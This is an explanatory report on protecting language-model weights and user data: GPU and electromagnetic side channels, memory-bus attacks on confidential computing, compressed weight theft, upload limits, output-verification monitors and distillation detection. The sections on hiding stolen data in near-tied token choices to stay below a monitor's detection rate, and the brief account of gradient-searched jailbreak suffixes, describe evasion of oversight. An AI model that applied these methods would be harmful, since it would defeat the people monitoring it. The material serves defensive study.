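A provider that closes every leak in its API can still lose secrets through the machines that run the model. Processors give off electromagnetic signals as they calculate, graphics processors can hold one user's data in memory after another user's program starts, and an intruder with enough control of a server can copy the weight files. Some of these routes reveal only a model's architecture, while others reveal its weights or what its users wrote and received. The access an attacker needs ranges from renting time on the same chip to opening the server's case.

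### Sharing a GPU with the victim

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and several programs may share one. Each program should see only its own data, but *LeftoverLocals* (2024) found that many GPUs did not enforce this. GPU programs use a small, fast area called local memory as scratch space, and on the vulnerable chips nothing cleared it between programs. The attacker runs a "listener", a program that reads local memory before writing to it and saves the contents. To test a chip, the researchers used a second program to fill local memory with recognisable values, then checked whether the listener had read them.

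The attacker only needs to be able to run ordinary code on the shared GPU. The leftover data can reveal the responses a language model gave to someone else, so the main victims are the users.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes how an attacker in the same position can read the weights. The attack uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. By flipping the right bits, the attacker can read any part of the GPU's memory, including a model that another customer has loaded there.

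The researchers identified the model by using the stolen numbers to calculate each layer's average weight, spread and share of zeros, then comparing these with the same statistics for known open models. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored 0.99 for similarity to the original Llama 2 and at most 0.29 for similarity to Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers left rebuilding a working copy to future work, but anyone who can read all of the memory already has the weights and mainly has to work out which numbers belong where.

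### Listening to the chip

An attacker who can get near the hardware doesn't need to run any code on it. A chip uses a little power and emits a weak electromagnetic signal whenever it changes a stored bit, and the signal is stronger when more bits change. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by a known input and stores the product where there was previously a zero. The attacker wants to know whether the weight is 3 or 5:

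| Known input | Product if the weight is 3 | Product if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9, or 1001 in binary: two bits change | 15, or 1111: four bits change |
| 5 | 15, or 1111: four bits change | 25, or 11001: three bits change |
| 11 | 33, or 100001: two bits change | 55, or 110111: five bits change |

If the three signals are weak, strong and weak, the weight is 3. Real signals are noisy, so the attacker records thousands or millions of runs and chooses the guess whose predictions correlate best with the recordings. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and the attacker can test one or a few weights at a time because the chip builds up each weighted sum in steps.

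*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to CSI NN, in which Batina and colleagues worked out the architecture of a network running on a small ARM microcontroller. GPUs are harder targets because they run thousands of calculations at once, and the signals from those calculations mask each other. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The attack assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture, can open the device and place a probe over the chip, and practises on an identical board first.

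*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that large models use for most of their arithmetic. Its method adds up the predicted signals from a group of calculations that use the same weight at the same moment, which takes far fewer recordings than predicting the signal from one calculation.

| Attack | Hardware and model | What the attacker learned | Effort |
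|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, image classifier with 16-bit weights | Weights | 10 days of recording, then 6 minutes per weight |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, image classifier with 8-bit weights | Weights | 1 day of recording, then 5 minutes per weight |
| Kraken, at the chip | Jetson Orin Nano, two-layer image network | All 288 weights of the first layer | An average of 100,000 or 300,000 recordings (the paper gives both) |
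| Kraken, at a distance | RTX 4090 graphics card, Llama 3.2 1B | That the signal depends on the weights | 300,000 recordings |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, Llama 3.2 1B | Output words, hidden states and the gist of prompts | 84,524 recordings to train the attack |

According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), BarraCUDA collected about 15 million recordings in 10 days. The BarraCUDA team thought a well-funded attacker could extract models of moderate size, since many computers can share the analysis. But at five minutes per weight, one computer would need about 67,000 years to analyze a large language model with 7 billion weights.

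Someone who adapts an open-weight model often trains only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. The *Kraken* paper points out that an attacker then has to recover only those added weights. But its measurements at a distance are still exploratory. The team placed an antenna 25 centimetres from a graphics card, and also a metre away behind glass, and found a statistical difference between recordings in which one weight of Llama 3.2 1B stayed fixed and recordings in which it varied. Recovering the weight's value from that difference could take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, about 18 trillion. It also requires holding part of the calculation constant, which is difficult in a language model and might need something as elaborate as a laser aimed at the chip.

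Alhalawani's group tried to obtain users' data. They attacked Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight model, so the attacker knows the final matrix W and can use the relation z = W · g described earlier. They trained a program to estimate the hidden state g from the signal that a Raspberry Pi emits while it multiplies by W, then multiplied the estimate by W to see which token scored highest. For 50 words on which they had trained the program, mostly medical and private terms, this method picked the right token out of 128,256 in 94.3% of cases. For other words, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases. They also used the estimated hidden states to reconstruct roughly what the user had asked.

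People often run models on their own devices to keep their conversations private. The experiment, though, was controlled so that the reply always had two tokens, with the keyword second, and the processor ran at a fixed speed. A long answer on a busy device would be harder to recover.

An attacker does not need measurements like these when the weights are stored or sent without protection. They can copy an unprotected file from a phone, and a web page that runs a model in the browser has to send the weights to the user's device. Inside a server, the weights travel from main memory to the GPU, and someone who records that connection can collect them if it is unencrypted.

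### Keeping weights encrypted while they are in use

Encrypting the weight files on disk protects them only in storage, because a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during the calculation too. The processor runs the program in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, encrypts whatever the program writes to memory, and decrypts it only inside the chip. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, this can prevent even the cloud provider from seeing what its own machine is computing.

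The owner of the data also needs to know that the machine works this way, and attestation provides the evidence. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, then signs a statement containing the measurement with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. A model's owner can send out encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation shows approved hardware running approved software.

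### Attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers disclosed a cheap way to defeat this protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a small circuit board, called an interposer, that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record everything that passes between the two. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from someone who has that control.

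The recorded data are encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled pattern. Suppose a program signs a message with a secret key and looks up one of four table entries for every two bits of the key. If the attacker has learned which pattern belongs to which entry, seeing the pattern for the third entry reveals that the two bits are 10. By doing this for every lookup, the attacker recovers the whole key without decrypting anything.

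Chuang's group used this method to extract an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could falsely certify any program as running under protection. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation by presenting a statement from a different computer, and ran a language-model application without protection. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted other signing keys despite a feature designed to hide encrypted memory from the machine's operator.

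In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published the day of the disclosure, Intel says that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in its own notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory.

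A second attack followed in September 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer from $159 worth of parts that drops writes to memory. The processor can check that data are encrypted but not that they are current, so when a write is dropped, it accepts the old data as valid. The interposer can be installed in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

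The team used lost writes on TDX, Intel's system for protecting virtual machines, to take over the tables that determine which memory a machine may use. They could then switch a victim's machine into debugging mode, copy its memory in readable form and put everything back. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation did not change. They could also start their own machine with a back door and replace its measurement with a trusted program's. A stricter memory setting blocks the attack on the victim's machine, but not the forged measurement.

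Attestation can also mislead a client over the network, because it identifies the software but not where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that a client could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

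### Releasing weights to a customer's hardware

Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own infrastructure, for example to keep data within their country. The developer then has to hand over weights that it would normally keep on its own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a system for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service called a key broker decides whether to unlock them:

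1. The customer's machine asks the broker for a single-use challenge.
2. The machine's processor, and its GPU if required, sign a statement that combines the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether the certificates are valid and unrevoked, and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

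The single-use challenge prevents a machine from reusing an old statement. The developer can also withdraw access later, although doing so presumably can't recover a copy that has already leaked.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The demonstration that outsiders can try is much weaker, because it runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying test suite passes all 91 checks, but these also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. They show that the protocol's logic works as written, but not that a particular machine is secure.

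OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that the standard "protects the model from the customer". Protecting a model from the customer is the hardest case for confidential computing, because the customer may own the building and can open the server. Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a false statement that the broker cannot tell from a genuine one. OPAQUE acknowledges the physical attacks but does not claim to have solved them.

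Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check where a machine is located, or accept only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. These checks help a developer who trusts a large cloud company's guards, but help much less if the approved building belongs to a customer the developer distrusts.

### How compression speeds up theft

An intruder who has taken over a server and found the decrypted weights still has to get these large files out. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 2 terabytes takes about 23 days. Compressing the files 16-fold reduces that to 1.4 days, and compressing them 100-fold reduces it to under 6 hours.

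Those two ratios come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Providers also compress models, but their compressed models have to run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy because repairing it with some extra training costs far less than training a model from scratch.

The method splits a layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared list of typical groups. If a group has eight weights and the list has 256 entries, the thief stores one 8-bit number per group, or 1 bit per weight instead of 16. Further rounds compress the remaining errors in the same way. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and briefly trains the model to repair it.

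Brown's group tested the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5% | 65.5% |
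| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The paper's figure of 16-fold compression corresponds to the second row, although the arithmetic gives 14-fold. The loss in that row is small. The larger model lost far more at a lower compression ratio, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller one. More training might have closed the gap.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. For Llama 3 70B, the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to compress by this measure, so high ratios may work for frontier models. But they did not run the compressed Llama model on any benchmark, so their experiments don't show that a model compressed this much would still be useful.

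Their model of a theft assumes that the defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker opens fake accounts and hides the weights in the model's answers. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper assumes 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits, 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of one tenth and 32-fold compression. These figures give:

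| What users receive | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the chance of finishing undetected through text alone from 0.2% to 83%. The detection rate is a guess, and the formula doesn't account for the possibility that a faster theft is easier to notice. Using images as well as text speeds up the theft 51-fold, a larger effect than that of compression.

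### Limits on outgoing data

A provider can cap how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed this because a model's total output might be no larger than the model itself. If the only connection out of a server can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day, even an intruder who fully controls the server cannot send more. Rinberg writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose.

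The cap can't be lower than what customers need. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model takes up 1 terabyte. A cap of 1 terabyte per day would delay a theft by only about a day. A reader separately estimated 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and a data centre's daily text, which leads to a similar conclusion.

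Compressing text before it leaves the machines allows a lower cap on outgoing data. A language model can do this by predicting each next token and storing only the information needed to correct its predictions. In tests on real chatbot conversations, a small model reduced text to 18% of its size, and versions specialised by subject reduced it to 9%. If text shrinks to about 10% of its size, the cap could fall to 100 gigabytes a day, and stealing 1 terabyte would take 10 days.

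The researchers also tried more extreme methods. Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly cut mathematics and programming answers to about 3% of their original size. In another scheme, a weaker model outside the protected area drafts an answer, then asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions, so the replies total ten bits. On harder tests, this corrected only 7% to 38% of the problems the weaker model got wrong, so it cannot yet replace ordinary answers.

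The thief can also compress the weights. With 16-fold compression, a 1-terabyte model shrinks to about 63 gigabytes, which would take 15 hours to send out under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. But that would use the whole allowance, and customers would notice that they had stopped getting answers. A thief who used only 1% of the allowance would need about two months, so the cap works best with monitoring that can detect a slow leak.

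### Checking that answers are honest

A compromised server can hide data in its choice of words. In the earlier example, the next token is "cold" with a probability of 67%, "warm" with 24% and "blue" with 9%. The server could return "cold" to send a 0 and "warm" to send a 1. Both words are plausible, so a reader would see nothing odd.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the choice of each token by fixing the randomness in advance. Software normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "cold" if it is below 0.67, "warm" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "blue" otherwise. If a secret starting value, the seed, determines each number, only one next token is correct at each step. A separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare the results. If the number is 0.5 and the answer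 contains "warm" instead of "cold", something is wrong. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server can process all the answer's tokens in parallel.

GPUs do not always round the same way, so if the number is almost exactly 0.67, an honest server may return "warm" where the trusted one computes "cold". An attacker can hide data in these close cases. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, on an open model with 30 billion parameters, these cases leave less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

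*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up, found problems in turning this into a working alarm. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the replay. The 2025 paper classed a token as dangerous only if it was unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top eight choices. It did not say how to combine these judgements over time, so the follow-up sounded the alarm at the first dangerous token. Under this rule, a simple attack that used only likely tokens never set off the alarm, but honest traffic from all four models set it off in at least 98% of trials.

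Their own method works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next answer will contain a suspicious mismatch, at odds based on honest traffic. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 200. However long the betting continues, an honest server has less than a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, provided that the traffic and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

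This monitor detected the simple attack in every trial, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to detect because they can hide data only where the choice between tokens was nearly tied. The monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model, but never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token from another, whose honest answers varied more.

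At 0.03 bits per token, one terabyte of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, could carry nearly 2 gigabytes of stolen data. An attacker who controlled all of a provider's servers would need about a year and a half to send a 1-terabyte model at that rate, or about a month after 16-fold compression. The trials ended after 250 answers, far fewer than such a theft would take, so the monitor might still detect it. A password or an encryption key, however, could leak in anywhere from a few answers to a few hundred.

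### Changing and marking the weights

Brown's group also tested ways to make the weights harder to steal or easier to trace. Training a model so that its weights compressed less well raised the compressed size by only 3% to 10%. Another idea is to keep altering the weights through symmetries, such as the one in attention described earlier, so that fragments stolen on different days do not fit together. A thief can undo much of this by converting each fragment to a standard form. The group repaired one layer altered this way with little effort, but found it much harder to rebuild a whole model.

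Watermarking worked better. The provider makes tiny changes to secretly chosen weights to encode a 128-bit message recording when and where that copy was in use. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second. The message was still readable without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the tests did not include an attacker who deliberately tries to erase it. A watermark cannot stop a theft, but it can help a company prove that a model is stolen and find out which server leaked it.

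### Security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights. Rinberg and colleagues summarise its five levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
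| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

Rinberg's group intended output checking to help a provider move from SL3 to SL4 and to lay the groundwork for SL5. The interposer attacks are relevant to several of these security levels. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that their board could be installed by a rogue technician, through tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by a government. The technician is the kind of insider SL3 is supposed to stop, while a government may have the resources expected of attackers at SL4 and SL5.

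No single measure is enough to put a company on a given level, because an attacker can choose another route. For instance, Brown's calculations assume that the thief has to send the weights over the network. An employee who can carry a storage drive out of the building avoids both the upload limit and the checks on the model's answers.

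## Secrecy of the internals as a basis for safety

Developers try to prevent the thefts described above because they can supervise a model on their own servers but not a stolen copy. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that US companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights. Secrecy gives developers a good deal of control, but it doesn't stop rivals from learning from a model's answers, and it also keeps out people who want to check the model.

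### Control over a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can record, filter or refuse it, or close the account that sent it. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for trying to copy its models, some of them less than two hours after they began.

Hosting also lets a provider repair a fault for every user at once. By August 2026, for example, the providers had changed their servers to stop the published attack on encrypted reasoning. A developer can't do this for leaked weights. Whoever holds them can keep running the old version, leave out the provider's filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it similarly warned that attackers might fine-tune the model to get round its refusals, and that OpenAI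 would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

Secrecy also prevents attackers from using the weights to compute gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output. If a model's output were 3x + 4y, the gradient would be (3, 4), and an attacker who wanted to raise the output would know that changing y has the larger effect.

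Suppose an attacker is looking for 20 tokens that make a forbidden answer more likely when added to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to replace one of the 20. An attacker who has the weights can roughly estimate the effect of every possible replacement from one gradient calculation, then test the most promising. Without the weights, the attacker would need about 2 million queries to compare every option, and would have to start again after each replacement.

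In practice the advantage is smaller, because an attacker can compute gradients on an open-weight model and try the resulting attacks on the hosted one. Many attacks on chatbots use persuasive wording instead of gradients.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Both reasons support the same policy, so outsiders can't tell from the policy how much each one matters.

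### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment. Cryptographers have since generalised this into Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

A cipher that moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, called the key, turns "hot" into "krw" when the key is 3. It is secure only while attackers don't know the method, because anyone who does can try all 25 keys in a few minutes. Modern ciphers have at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so they stay secure even though standards bodies publish their designs in full. Keeping only the key secret is also more practical, because many people have to know a design and replacing it can take years, whereas very few need the key and the owner can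 change it at once.

A model's architecture is clearly part of the design. The weights are harder to classify. They are secret, and nobody could guess billions of numbers, so in those respects they resemble a key. In others they don't:

| | Cipher key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes for a 256-bit key | About 1 terabyte for a frontier model, on the rough estimate by Rinberg and colleagues |
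| Where the secret has to be | It can stay inside one small chip | In the memory of every group of GPUs that runs the model |
| What normal use reveals | Nothing practical, if the cipher is sound | Every answer depends on the weights, and some APIs once revealed the whole final layer |
| What the owner can do after a leak | Generate a new key, so that the old one opens nothing new | Train a new model, while the leaked one works as well as before |

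The most important difference between weights and passwords is what happens after a leak. A stolen password is useful only while some system accepts it, but stolen weights are useful by themselves. The weights are the asset that needs protecting, yet some schemes also use them as a key. One is the ellipsoid signature, which a provider could not replace after a leak without changing the model.

Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a claim about a model's safety should still hold if an attacker had the weights. A company can keep its weights secret and meet that standard by testing the model as though they had leaked. If the model fails such a test, its safety depends on a terabyte of data staying secret on machines that many employees and suppliers can reach. The principle doesn't imply that developers should publish their weights. Publishing a cipher's design helps its users because researchers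 can find flaws and the designers can fix them. Researchers can find flaws in a published model too, but the developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

### Copying a model through its answers

As CNAS points out, distillation bypasses the defences companies have built to protect their weights. The copier sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers to those prompts.

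Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each answer is

loss = −Σ ln p(token | everything before it)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. Suppose the teacher completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold", and the student gives "cold" a probability of only 20%. The loss for that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training adjusts the student's weights to make "cold" more likely, and at 60% the loss falls to 0.51. The copier repeats this for every token of every answer.

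Training a student on the model's answers works even if the API returns no probabilities. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "cold" a probability of 67%, "warm" 24% and "blue" 9%. A copier who asks the same question 1,000 times gets "cold" about 670 times, "warm" 240 times and "blue" 90 times. The student's average loss over those answers is lowest when its probabilities match these shares. Withholding logprobs therefore makes the copier send more queries but doesn't hide these probabilities, so it protects the final layer much better than it protects the model's behaviour.

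A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student generates several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The student learns from its own attempts, so the teacher never has to write out a solution. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that used Claude in this way.

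How well a student model copies its teacher depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning it is trained on. 许 reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Using the full reasoning therefore cut failures by about 30%. O'Shei reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage when it trained students on programming and defensive security tasks.

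These tests measured accuracy, not fidelity as Jagielski and colleagues defined it. A student might solve 80% of the problems but fail on different ones than its teacher does.

The Anthropic result also shows that hiding the reasoning does not fully prevent distillation. A student model trained on summaries still solved more than 70% of the problems, although some of that ability may have come from its earlier training. To prevent distillation completely, a provider would have to stop giving useful answers.

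The law doesn't treat a model's ordinary outputs as trade secrets either. LawAI, a research institute, explains that a trade secret is information its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, while anyone with an account can get a model's outputs. A developer has a stronger case if the copier used coordinated proxy accounts, or extracted hidden instructions with deceptive prompts, because an ordinary customer would not have learned as much.

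### Campaigns against American models

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it tried to copy | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and ways to answer politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship | Request data that led to specific researchers |
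| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

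Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across all three campaigns, the average account sent about 670 requests, no more than a busy programmer might send.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, but it described its evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement. It also has an interest in the conclusion. In the same post, it argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends partly on copying, and that this strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to them. But OpenAI independently made a similar allegation, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get past its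 access restrictions and collect its models' outputs, as Just Security reports.

In a memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that campaigns based mainly in China used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the passage. China's embassy called the allegation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

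Kratsios also doubted that such copies were as good as the originals. He argued in the memo that, as methods of detecting and blocking distillation improve, developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the integrity and reliability of their models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that the administration planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with US companies.

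The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in joint advisory AA26-251A, issued on September 8. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

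The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek allegedly copied doesn't fit its dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 appeared in early 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but either the dates or the list must be wrong. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. These errors don't refute the general allegation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

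The agencies also allege that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers had already objected to this claim in July, when US officials first made it, because they saw no evidence for it. Fable 5 had then been on sale for only about six weeks, a short time to collect data and train on it, although MiniMax's change of target within a day suggests that a prepared company can begin almost at once.

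SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies' claim about the Chinese government is an inference and that they presented no direct evidence for it.

As of September 10, Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, knew of no public response from any of the six companies to the specific allegations. The Chinese government responded instead. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance but didn't address the details. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use,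 including American ones. In July, the ministry had said that many US companies distil Chinese models.

American critics also see a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the US developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material in their own training data. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale, the breaches of the providers' terms and the disguised accounts. Whether the conduct was wrong is a separate question from what it implies for secrecy, and even the agencies' account involves no theft of weights.

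### Detecting copiers in the traffic

A single request from someone trying to copy a model usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The copying becomes visible only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) therefore tests whole batches of requests.

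Their detector turns each request into an embedding and measures how similar pairs of requests are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares a new batch with past requests from honest customers:

score = (average similarity within the honest batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches)

Suppose honest requests have an average similarity of 0.3. If the new batch is equally varied and covers the same subjects, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If it consists of repetitive medical questions, the similarity might be 0.6 within the batch and 0.25 between the two batches, for a score of 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4. This statistic is called maximum mean discrepancy.

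The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing pairs of honest batches and taking the score that 95% of the pairs stay below, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. In the experiments, only 0.3% of honest batches set off false alarms, compared with the roughly 5% expected from this threshold. This is presumably because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 comparisons, which evens out chance differences.

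The team tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, in batches of 1,500 requests:

| Share of the batch sent by the attacker | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25%, 50% or 100% | 100% |

An older method, based on how far each request lies from the average, caught more of the batches with a 5% share (70.5%) but wrongly flagged 14.2% of honest batches.

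Real campaigns would be harder to detect. Most of the normal traffic in the tests came from standard research datasets, such as film reviews and news stories, which cover a much narrower range than the requests a general chatbot receives. The average account in Anthropic's February disclosure sent fewer than half the requests needed to fill one batch. If the provider instead fills batches with traffic from all its customers, the copier's share may be far below 5%. The provider therefore first has to work out which accounts belong together, using clues such as shared payment details and synchronised timing, as Anthropic did with DeepSeek's accounts.

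Copiers also spread their requests over several providers, so no single company sees a whole campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The three agencies want cloud companies and resellers to join such exchanges.

The think tank IAPS concludes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to change the behaviour of companies accused of copying models, since they presumably knew they were breaking the providers' terms and went ahead anyway.

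### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, so that the stolen data are worth less. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of argument, and variations in style. The provider wouldn't tell the customer, because a copier who knew about the change could switch to another account.

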